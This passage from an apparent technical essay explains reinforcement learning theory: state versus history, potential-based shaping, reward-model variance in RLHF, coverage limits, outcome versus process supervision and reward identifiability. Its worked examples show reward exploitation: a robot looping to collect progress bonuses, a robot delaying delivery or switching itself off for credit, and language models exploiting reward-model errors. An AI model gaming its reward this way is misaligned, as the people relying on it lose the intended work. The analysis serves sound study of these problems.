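Yuan and Xie don't name the metric for the first two rows, but the figures for the current board match those in their fuller results, which give the average percentage of successes over 128 attempts at each puzzle. In those results, the version with only the moves scores slightly differently, at 93.5, 2.3 and 0.1.

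The version of the model that sees the current board gets help keeping track of it, while the version that sees only the moves has to work out the board itself. The board shown to the first version comes from the real puzzle environment during training. During testing, it comes from a second language model, which Yuan and Xie trained on roughly 90,000 to 175,000 examples per puzzle to predict the board after each move. Neither version may write down any reasoning before it moves.

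The control helps separate these effects. On the averaged figures, adding the boards to the history accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement on Sokoban and three-fifths of that on Futoshiki. Removing the history accounts for the rest. The model doesn't need the extra history to choose a move, but including it makes the task harder to learn, perhaps because the model picks up accidental patterns in it.

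The experiment also shows that a model can be able to represent a policy that reinforcement learning fails to produce. Yuan and Xie trained the version given only the moves on a larger set of 24,000 solved Futoshiki examples, without reinforcement learning, and it succeeded 57.9% of the time. The same model with the same input could therefore represent a fairly good policy, but the usual training, with fewer examples followed by a reward at the end of each puzzle, left it at 0.1%. On Sokoban, a larger set of examples brought it only to 2.2%, compared with 56.2% for the version given the current board.

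Boards are easier to learn from partly because many histories lead to the same board. If a puzzle has six blanks, correct moves can lead to 64 boards through 1,957 sequences. With ten blanks, there are 1,024 boards and nearly ten million sequences. The Sudoku puzzles had six blanks and the Futoshiki puzzles eight to ten, which fits the small gap on Sudoku and the large gap on Futoshiki. But a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, showed the opposite pattern. With only the moves, it scored 0 on Sudoku and 61.3 on Futoshiki, so the number of histories can't be the whole explanation here either.

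Yuan and Xie also give a theoretical argument, for environments without chance. They show that the gap between the best policy's average return, $J(\pi^\star)$, and that of the best policy found during training is at most

$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimisation, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in estimating how good each action is, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the chance of predicting the next state wrongly. $C$ is large if the learner rarely reaches the situations that the best policy reaches. For a learner that uses action histories, each situation is a whole history, and the last term disappears. In the worst case, $C$ for histories grows exponentially with $H$, while $C$ for states can stay much smaller.

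This compares two upper limits, so it doesn't prove that a learner with histories must do badly. In the combination lock, only one sequence of actions leads to the tenth position by the tenth step, so $C$ is the same for both learners. Any advantage of using the state must then come from more accurate estimates. The last term can also be large. With ten steps and one wrong prediction in a thousand, it is 2, and the highest possible return is 10.

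### Can a large model build its own memory?

The results with hidden boards may have little bearing on how people use language models, because a model that can write down its reasoning can keep its own record of the board. Yuan and Xie turned off written reasoning because the model otherwise used it to predict future boards, which would have defeated the purpose of the comparison. They also describe work by Aghajohari and colleagues in which a model reasons in fixed-size chunks. During reinforcement learning, that model learned to end each chunk with a short text from which it could continue after losing the rest.

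Many agents can also look up the current state instead of reconstructing it. A programming agent doesn't need to remember every edit if it can open the file and run the tests. Yuan and Xie suggest the current code and the latest test results as a natural state for such an agent.

These are good reasons to doubt that someone must design the memory by hand, but a short summary of the past isn't automatically an adequate state. It is adequate only if any two histories that share it lead to the same future rewards and the same probabilities of what happens next, whatever the agent does. "The robot has made two trips and delivered one cup" may accurately summarise a morning, but it leaves out whether anyone is still waiting. As Yuan and Xie point out, existing methods for summarising a model's context don't enforce this condition, so the model has to learn from experience which details to keep.

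Brozovich and colleagues propose a way to train the memory directly. One network, the predictor, reads the history and estimates the probability that the robot will eventually meet the goal. A second network chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. Nobody has to build an automaton. Brozovich and colleagues report good results even on a task that requires unlimited counting.

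They prove that the predictor's features are enough for an optimal policy if any two different memory states lead to clearly different chances of success and the predictor estimates those chances accurately. The coffee robot could easily violate the first condition. Suppose people ask for either coffee or tea, and the robot is equally good at making both. Its chance of success is the same after either request, so a predictor could be perfectly accurate without recording which drink the person wanted. At the start of training, a robot that never delivers anything has no chance of success whether or not someone has asked, so an accurate predictor need not record the request at all.

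## Why do rewards with the same best policy teach at different speeds?

If Alice rewards only deliveries, the robot gets no guidance until its first delivery, so she may want to reward progress as well. Abel and colleagues call such extra rewards "bread crumbs". A robot can need hundreds of times more practice with one reward function than with another that has the same best policy.

### Ten buttons in a row

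Suppose the robot takes ten steps down a corridor and presses a left or a right button at each one. A machine at the end pours coffee only if all ten presses match a fixed sequence. This resembles the combination lock Yuan and Xie used, except that here a wrong press doesn't send the robot back. The state records the current step and whether every press so far has been correct.

Alice first gives a reward of 1 for the coffee and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward, because most of what the robot does earns nothing. A robot that presses at random gets coffee once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs on average. With twenty steps instead of ten, it would need over a million runs on average.

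A robot that uses Q-learning adjusts each entry in its table using the reward it has just received and its current estimate for the next state, so the first cup of coffee changes only the entry for the tenth press. To change the entry for the ninth press, the robot has to get nine presses right by luck, which takes another 512 runs on average, and so on back to the first press. On average, the robot needs 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 runs before it learns anything about the first button. A robot that stored its first successful run and replayed it from the end would need about half as many.

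Alice then tries a dense reward, which gives the robot feedback at nearly every step. The robot gets 0.1 for each right press until its first mistake. If it gets nothing for a press, the other button was the right one, so each failed run shows it the right button for the press it got wrong. The robot fails at most ten times, or five times on average if it starts by guessing.

The best policy is still to press the right sequence, which earns 1. But the dense reward doesn't preserve Alice's ranking of the other policies, since nine right presses followed by a wrong one now earn 0.9 even though she gets no coffee.

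### Hints that cancel out

Alice can keep the feedback without changing the ranking. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this with potential-based shaping, which Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, summarise. Alice gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it earns the usual reward plus

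$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Almost everything cancels, because the robot gains the potential of each state when it arrives and loses it, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the first and last states remain. If Alice sets the potential of every final state to 0, the sum is just $-\Phi(s_0)$. The same is true of an endless run with bounded potentials, because the discount shrinks the other term to nothing. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount:

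$$V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(s_0) = V^{\pi}_{\text{old}}(s_0) - \Phi(s_0).$$

So the best policy stays the same, and so does the order of all the others.

In the corridor, Alice can set the potential to 0.1 for each right press so far, and to 0 once the robot has made a mistake or finished. Without discounting, each of the first nine right presses earns 0.1. The tenth earns 1 for the coffee and loses the accumulated 0.9, for a net 0.1. The robot still learns from every mistake, even though getting nine presses right and the tenth wrong loses the 0.9 and leaves a total of 0, as it did under the sparse reward.

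The ideal potential is the value of the best policy, $V^*(s)$. With that choice, the best action in each state earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less than 0, so the robot doesn't need to look further than the next step. But Alice would have to solve the task to know this potential. In practice she has to guess, and a bad guess can slow the robot down. If she bases the potential on straight-line distance to the desk and a wall is in the way, the hints will keep sending the robot to the wall.

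### A progress bonus worth exploiting

Suppose the desk is five metres away, the robot moves one metre per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Alice gives a reward of 1 for the delivery, which ends the run, and a bonus of 0.1 for every metre the robot moves closer to the desk. She subtracts nothing when it moves away.

If the robot goes straight to the desk, its bonuses are worth about 0.49 and the delivery about 0.96, for a return of 1.45. Stepping forward and back forever earns 0.1 on every second step, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03, so the best policy is now to do that and never deliver the coffee.

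Potential-based shaping removes this profit. If the potential is 0.1 for each metre gained, the first step forward earns 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The step back earns −0.1, but it comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.099 and the loop earns nothing overall. If Alice had left $\gamma$ out of the formula, the step forward would earn 0.1 and each loop would make a profit of 0.001.

The rule about final states matters for a similar reason. Suppose the robot can switch itself off one metre from the desk, where the potential is 0.4. If the "off" state keeps that potential, the robot gets credit for a cup it never delivered.

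### Denser rewards in experiments

Abel and colleagues compared learning speeds in the grid with one fire square and one goal square. This time a move slipped sideways with probability 0.35. They chose two acceptable policies, used their linear program to find a reward function for those policies, and trained a Q-learner on it. They trained a second Q-learner on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. After each run through the grid, they measured how closely each learner's current policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

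With the designed reward, the learner soon matched an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and levelled off slightly below a perfect match. But the two rewards have different best policies, so the experiment doesn't isolate learning speed. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they always chose a safe direction and relied on a slip to carry the learner forward, rather than moving directly towards the goal. The usual reward favours different behaviour, which the measure counts as an error. The designed reward also gave the learner a lot of help, because the linear program that produces it needs the acceptable policies and a full description of the grid, which would be enough to install an acceptable policy without training.

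Adalat and Belardinelli tested dense rewards that need less knowledge of the answer. Each reward grades how well the agent satisfies a temporal logic formula, such as "stay balanced", on a scale from 0 to 1. A sparse reward would instead depend on whether the formula is true or false. They measured average task completion over all of training in 12 simulated environments, so faster learners score higher.

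Graded rewards did better than true-or-false rewards in 11 of the 12 environments. They did much better in Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing itself up (95% against 5%), and in Pendulum (72% against 45%), but in most of the others the difference was a few points or less. The true-or-false reward did better in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, by 62% to 59%. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that simple distance measures in grids ignore obstacles and so encourage exploration in the wrong places.

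These graded rewards aren't potential-based, so they may change the best policy as well as how fast the agent learns. The completion scores are also graded. In one environment, for example, the score is the average of the same two quantities the graded reward uses, which gives that reward an advantage. Handwritten rewards for each environment still did better than the graded ones in 9 of the 12 environments, sometimes using information the agent didn't have.

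### Accurate scores that hardly differ

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use people's comparisons between replies to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is. They then train the language model to produce replies that get high scores from the reward model. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of reply pairs it ranks correctly.

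*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach very slowly. Suppose a language model gives one of two replies to a prompt, each half the time. One reward model scores the better reply 0.51 and the worse one 0.50, while another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the replies correctly, so both are perfectly accurate. But training makes a reply more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average, so the first adjustment is 100 times smaller with the first reward model.

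Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance. For replies $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the current language model, it equals

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\bigr].$$

In the example, the variances are 0.000025 and 0.25. The main theorem gives a lower bound, proportional to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. Here $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. A variance 10,000 times smaller makes this bound about 22 times higher. The theorem covers gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's scores.

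Razin and colleagues also show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small, so the slope can't steepen quickly. The proof needs this step because learning that starts slowly could otherwise speed up soon afterwards.

Multiplying every score by 100 would solve the problem in the example. But developers usually put reward models on a common scale, and if most of that scale separates gibberish from sense, two sensible replies may get nearly the same score. GRPO, a training method that Yuan and Xie describe, rescales the scores within each group of replies to the same prompt. That should enlarge small differences, but the theorems don't include this step.

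A language model can learn quickly from a very inaccurate reward model. The reward model can put nearly every pair of replies in the wrong order, as long as it scores one good reply much higher than all the rest. How fast the language model learns then depends on how often it already gives that reply. For the same reason, a reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another that almost never gives that reply. Both results assume that the language model can adjust the probability of each complete reply separately, as if the probabilities were entries in a table.

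To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. In place of human judgments, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's replies and replies from a public dataset. They also used a reward model that kept the true order of all replies but made their scores closer together.

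| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's replies | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's replies | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, so the exact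 figures don't mean much.

The advantage of the imperfect reward models didn't last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, because the language model was exploiting errors in the scores. Another experiment used four publicly available reward models. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own scores for every language model, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

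Accuracy matters more when a user doesn't train the language model, but generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which reply the user keeps, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Finding a good answer in the first place

No reward can reinforce an answer that the language model never gives. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this into a lower limit on the cost of training. They start from the base model, the language model before reinforcement learning, and define its coverage coefficient as

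$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^\star(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the best policy. It is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model before finding a good one by chance.

In the corridor, a base model that presses at random has a coverage coefficient of about 1,024. A base model that gets each press right 90% of the time completes the sequence in 35% of runs, and its coefficient is only about 3. If the corridor had a hundred steps, the coefficient at that same accuracy would be about 38,000.

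The best policy here maximises reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. Developers often use such a penalty to preserve what the base model has already learned. If rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$, Foster and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of answers an algorithm has to generate is at least roughly

$$\min\bigl\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\bigr\}.$$

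An algorithm can avoid this limit only by getting scores for a large fraction of all possible answers, which is infeasible for long texts. The exponential term is there because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy can make an answer at most about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the base model. If the base model gives a brilliant answer once in a billion attempts, the best policy gives it at most about once in 45,000.

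In the proof, one prompt has a single good answer among many others, and the algorithm doesn't know which it is. The algorithm can either sample from the base model until it gets that answer, or search for parameter settings that make the answer likely. The number of attempts this search takes grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The lower limit applies to the number of answers the model generates, which can be far larger than the number someone has to score. If an answer's reward depends on a modest number of features, scoring a varied selection of answers can be enough to learn what makes an answer good, but the model still has to generate a good answer. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm generates many answers and, in its first phase, requests scores only for those whose features differ enough from what it has already seen. The number of answers it generates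 is within a polynomial factor of the lower limit.

Yuan and Xie read this result as evidence that the usual methods mostly sharpen abilities the base model already has, but the theorem covers only a simple class of models, equivalent to training only the last layer, and algorithms that can use the model only by sampling from it. It also concerns a search for complete answers. Foster and colleagues show that, under an extra assumption about the best policy, an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the coverage of each step instead. For a random presser in the corridor, that coverage is about 2 rather than 1,024.

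Extra feedback can also change how many runs the robot needs to learn. If Alice first rewards the robot for getting five presses right, it earns that reward by luck once in 32 runs. Once it has learned those five, the remaining five also take about 32 runs to find.

### Rewarding each step or only the result

Developers who train models to solve maths problems face this choice. They can check only the final answer (outcome supervision) or judge each step of the reasoning (process supervision), which costs much more if people do the judging. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an early comparison by Lightman and colleagues. They trained a verifier, a model that assesses candidate solutions, on human judgements of each step. Performance was about 8% better with this verifier than with one trained on final answers.

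*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, under some conditions, feedback on each step doesn't greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. The paper considers a learner that has a fixed set of recorded runs and sees only the total reward of each one. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then uses them as if someone had supplied them.

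Suppose the corridor pays 0.1 for every right press, regardless of the other presses, but the robot sees only the total at the end. It can record the total for one run and then for ten more, each changing a different press from the first run. If changing the third press raises the total, the new press is right. Eleven runs are enough to learn the whole sequence, far fewer than 1,024. If the robot saw a separate reward for each press, one run would be enough.

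For a policy $\pi$, Jia and colleagues show that the error in its estimated value is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded runs do. If a robot pressed at random in its recorded runs, it made each right press half the time, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the best policy is 2. Earlier analyses often needed the same ratio for whole trajectories, which is 1,024 here.

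This result doesn't help with the original corridor, where only a perfect sequence earns anything. The state there has to include whether every earlier press was right. Only one random run in 512 reaches the last step without a mistake, and half of those runs then make the right final press, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is also 1,024. Outcome supervision is manageable in the easier corridor because the total reflects partial success.

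Even then, the factors that depend on the number of steps can be large. Suppose the robot receives only "pass" or "fail", and the chance of a pass equals the share of right presses. With ten steps, one press changes that chance by 10 percentage points, and it takes about 400 random runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With a hundred steps, it takes about 40,000. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up for a lower bound on learning from outcomes.

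Jia and colleagues suggest that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in current algorithms, since the data contain enough information. But their main theorem assumes recorded runs with good coverage, which a learner that has to explore for itself may not have. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback for such learners, using a problem that existing algorithms solve efficiently when they receive a reward at every step.

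Developers can also produce step rewards automatically, by letting a model continue from a partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding each step by the success rate that follows it can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the coffee robot is already at the desk and is certain to succeed if it delivers now. If it waits a step, someone knocks the cup over 10% of the time, so the success rate after waiting is 0.9. Delivering at once earns 1, but waiting and then delivering earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 on average, so the robot learns to wait.

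The solution is to reward the change in the success rate, called the advantage. Delivering then earns 0 and waiting earns −0.1. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. This works because the success rate acts as the potential in potential-based shaping and cancels in the same way.

### Rewriting the task so that an agent can learn it

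Alice may describe a task correctly but too loosely to guide a learner. Suppose she asks the robot to go through the middle room and then to the desk, and part of the middle room is a pit. A robot that falls into the pit has completed the first part of the task, but it can never reach the desk.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that tries to repair such descriptions. It works on tasks made up of stages. In each stage, the agent must reach one region while avoiding others. When an agent keeps failing at a stage, AutoSpec examines the agent's recorded runs and tries four kinds of change in turn. It can redraw the target or the forbidden region, add a waypoint, restrict where the stage begins, or look for another route. It keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a chosen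 threshold.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested these changes on grids of rooms designed to cause particular failures:

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target includes a trap | Shrink the target to places that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path is dangerous | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The path is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
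| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | Keep only the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

In randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% and the average training time from 240 to 390 seconds.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the new description also satisfies the original. This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies. AutoSpec can exclude trajectories that Alice would have accepted, including those the best policy would produce. For instance, if the robot has only reached the left side of the desk, AutoSpec may remove the right side from the target, even if that side is easier to reach.

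AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to work from. On a complicated task with 100 rooms, it raised the success rate from nearly 0 to about 60% when used with a learning algorithm that concentrated on one stage at a time. Another algorithm divided its practice among all the stages and never completed several of them, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to calculate a new target or a waypoint, and it reported that it couldn't refine the task.

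## Can a preference be recovered from finite feedback?

If Alice can't write down a reward function, she can judge examples of the robot's behaviour and let a learner infer her preference from those judgments. Suppose a run consists of ten choices between left and right, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories. Alice watches 100 of them and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable.

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label all the trajectories, and every mark she makes rules out half of those that remain. After 100 marks, 2⁹²⁴ complete labellings still fit, or about 10²⁷⁸. For any trajectory she hasn't marked, exactly half of these labellings count it as acceptable, because each one can be paired with another that differs only on that trajectory. Her marks alone don't favour either label, so anything the robot concludes about the other 924 trajectories comes from its inductive bias.

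### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show the same thing for learning in general. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every complete labelling is equally likely. All learners then do equally well on the trajectories Alice hasn't marked. A learner that copies her mark for the most similar example is right half the time on average, and so is one that predicts the opposite mark.

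But Alice's preference is very unlikely to look like a random labelling. Her rule may be as short as "go left at the fourth choice", whereas fewer than one labelling in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the plain list of its 1,024 marks.

Knowing that the rule is short helps a lot. Suppose it is on a list of a million candidates, and Alice marks 100 trajectories chosen at random. A candidate that is wrong about more than 20% of trajectories has less than a 0.8¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 in 10 billion, of fitting all her marks. The chance that at least one such candidate on the list fits is at most about 1 in 5,000, so a rule on the list that fits all her marks is almost certainly right about at least 80% of trajectories.

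*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that the problems people care about across machine learning share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure.

### Simple in which language?

Somebody still has to draw up the list. Suppose that in all 100 runs Alice marked, the robot happened to go left at the first choice. She accepted the runs in which it went left again at the second choice and rejected the others. "Go left at the second choice" fits her marks, but so does "repeat the first choice". A language with words for left and right makes "go left" the simpler rule, while a language that records only changes of direction favours "repeat". The rules disagree about all 512 trajectories that begin with a right turn. (A random sample of runs would probably have separated these two rules, but many other pairs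 would remain.)

Switching programming languages can change the length of the shortest program for a task only by a limited amount, because a program of fixed length translates one language into the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that for a learner that predicts a computable sequence, changing the language changes the limit on its errors only by a constant. That constant hardly matters with endless data, but a constant of 500 would be five times the number of marks Alice has made.

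For a learner that acts, there may be no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They show that an unlucky choice of programming language can put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but never gives it any reward after it departs from that policy. The agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects even a tiny reward from doing so, so it never finds out that it could still get reward after departing. Similarly, a robot that assumes every right turn ends in disaster never turns right, so Alice never gets a run with a right turn to mark.

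Extra exploration reduces this problem, and Leike and Hutter's examples are contrived. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring the learner's language to be natural, for instance easy to translate into some reference language, only moves the choice to the reference language. A preference for simplicity is an inductive bias like any other, and it helps if what is simple for the learner is also simple for Alice.

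### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model on people's comparisons between replies, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores on-time coffee 2 and late coffee 1. It then predicts that Alice will prefer on-time coffee 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. This loss is 0.31 if Alice picks on-time coffee and 1.31 if she picks late coffee, so an unexpected choice changes the model more. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit just as well.

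The formula assumes that one set of scores lies behind all the choices. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is unreasonable when developers pool the choices of many people. Suppose Alice ranks three replies A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Ann ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce that cycle, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score.

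Comparisons also carry little information. Each provides at most one bit, and a complete ranking of 1,024 trajectories requires nearly 8,800 bits. A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as the data.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what a learner could recover from unlimited feedback. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

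Suppose Alice compares whole runs over and over, and her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The learner still can't determine two things about her reward function. It can't detect potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, but such shaping doesn't affect the order of the policies. It also can't learn the rewards for situations no run can reach, such as meeting a fallen colleague if nobody can fall over in the training office.

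Alice's mistakes help the learner. If she never made any, her comparisons would reveal only the order of the trajectories, and returns of 10, 6 and 0 for on-time, late and spilled coffee would fit as well as 10, 4 and 0. The best policy can differ between these two sets of returns when chance plays a part, as the hasty and cautious policies showed earlier. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Alice would wrongly prefer late coffee to on-time coffee about 18 times in 1,000 with the first set, and 2 or 3 times in 1,000 with the second. The learner could therefore tell the sets apart, but only after she had repeated the comparison hundreds of times, and only if her mistakes followed this formula, which mistakes caused by fatigue would not.

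Asking Alice about a gamble is much more efficient. She could say whether she prefers late coffee for certain or a coin toss between on-time and spilled coffee. The toss is worth 5 under both sets of returns, while late coffee is worth 6 under one and 4 under the other, so a single reliable answer distinguishes the two sets. Skalse and colleagues show that a full set of preferences between gambles determines the reward function except for its scale and the two harmless or unreachable parts described above.

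Demonstrations leave more uncertainty about the reward function, especially if the robot will work somewhere new. Suppose a shortcut leads to the desk 80% of the time and otherwise gets the robot stuck, and either outcome ends the run. An expert's decision to take the shortcut depends only on its average reward. This is 0.8 if reaching the desk is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth 0, but also if reaching the desk is worth 0 and getting stuck is worth 4. In a building where the robot gets stuck half the time, the first reward function values the shortcut at 0.5, while the second, which rewards getting stuck, values it at 2.

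Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change, because a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give those actions any average reward. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. In this example, one comparison between reaching the desk and getting stuck would rule out the absurd reward function. Demonstrations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

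All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how Alice produces her feedback. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold perfectly, and the planner and reward pairs discussed earlier show how badly a wrong model can mislead the learner.

### Labels for whole histories

A person who watches a whole trajectory may judge a late event differently because of an earlier one. Most reward-learning methods around 2020 ignored this and treated a person's judgement as the sum of separate judgements of each step. In 2022, Early, Bewley and colleagues tried to learn history-based rewards from only the total return of each trajectory, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*.

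They used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a short list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network updated its hidden state and predicted a reward. Training adjusted the network until the predicted rewards added up to the label for the whole run, so it had to learn what to store in the hidden state and what rewards to predict at the same time.

In one task, treasure gave the agent a reward only if it had already collected a key, but the state contained only the agent's position. A model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.8 in predicting returns, and the best-designed LSTM had an error of 0.4. In another task, the treasure gave the agent −1 point per step for the first 50 steps and +1 point per step after that. The model without memory had an error of 131 on this task, and the LSTM had an error of 0.6.

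Early and colleagues then trained agents on the predicted rewards and let them see the hidden state, which served the same purpose as the memory bit in the coffee task. These agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and the true hidden information, and did better on two of the five tasks. Agents with the true rewards but no memory did poorly.

The labels came from a program, so the experiments don't show that the method works with human judgements. Early and colleagues did test the effect of errors by swapping labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best LSTM did as badly as the memoryless model with no labels swapped. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the hidden state, which a developer working from human judgements would not know.

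Reward models for language models usually depend on history too. As Swamy and colleagues note, such a model scores the prompt and the complete reply together. It can therefore penalise a contradiction between the reply's first and last paragraphs, but it doesn't recover a separate reward for each step.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, consider people whose attitude to risk depends on what they have already earned. Someone who has €1,000 may gamble for €150 rather than take a guaranteed €50, while someone with nothing takes the €50. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows the reward for each step and must infer the utility the person assigns to the total reward. Even if the learner knows the person's complete policy in one environment, a range of utilities fits it, and some of them predict the wrong behaviour when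 the rewards or transition probabilities change. Here too, demonstrations from several environments narrow the range.

### A good fit and a bad policy

A reward model can fit its labels well and still train a poor agent, as happened in the hardest task that Early and colleagues used. A simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. The LSTM design with the lowest error in predicting returns trained agents that almost never hovered. It had learned to predict total returns, but the step rewards extracted from it were very inaccurate. Another design had a slightly higher error on returns but far more accurate step rewards, and its agents learned to hover reliably.

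A reward model that scores nearly every trajectory accurately may still lead to a bad policy, because training a policy is a search for high scores, and an error can produce the highest one. Suppose 512 of the 1,024 trajectories are worth 1 to Alice and the other 512 are worth 0. A reward model scores them all correctly, except that it gives one of the worthless trajectories a score of 2. It correctly ranks 99.8% of the pairs in which one trajectory is really better. But the policy with the highest predicted reward always follows the misjudged trajectory, so its true value is 0.

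A strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting policy can prevent this. Suppose the robot starts by choosing at random, and the penalty is the one Foster and colleagues analysed, with weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy follows the misjudged trajectory about 1% of the time and a good one 87% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it follows the misjudged trajectory about 98% of the time.

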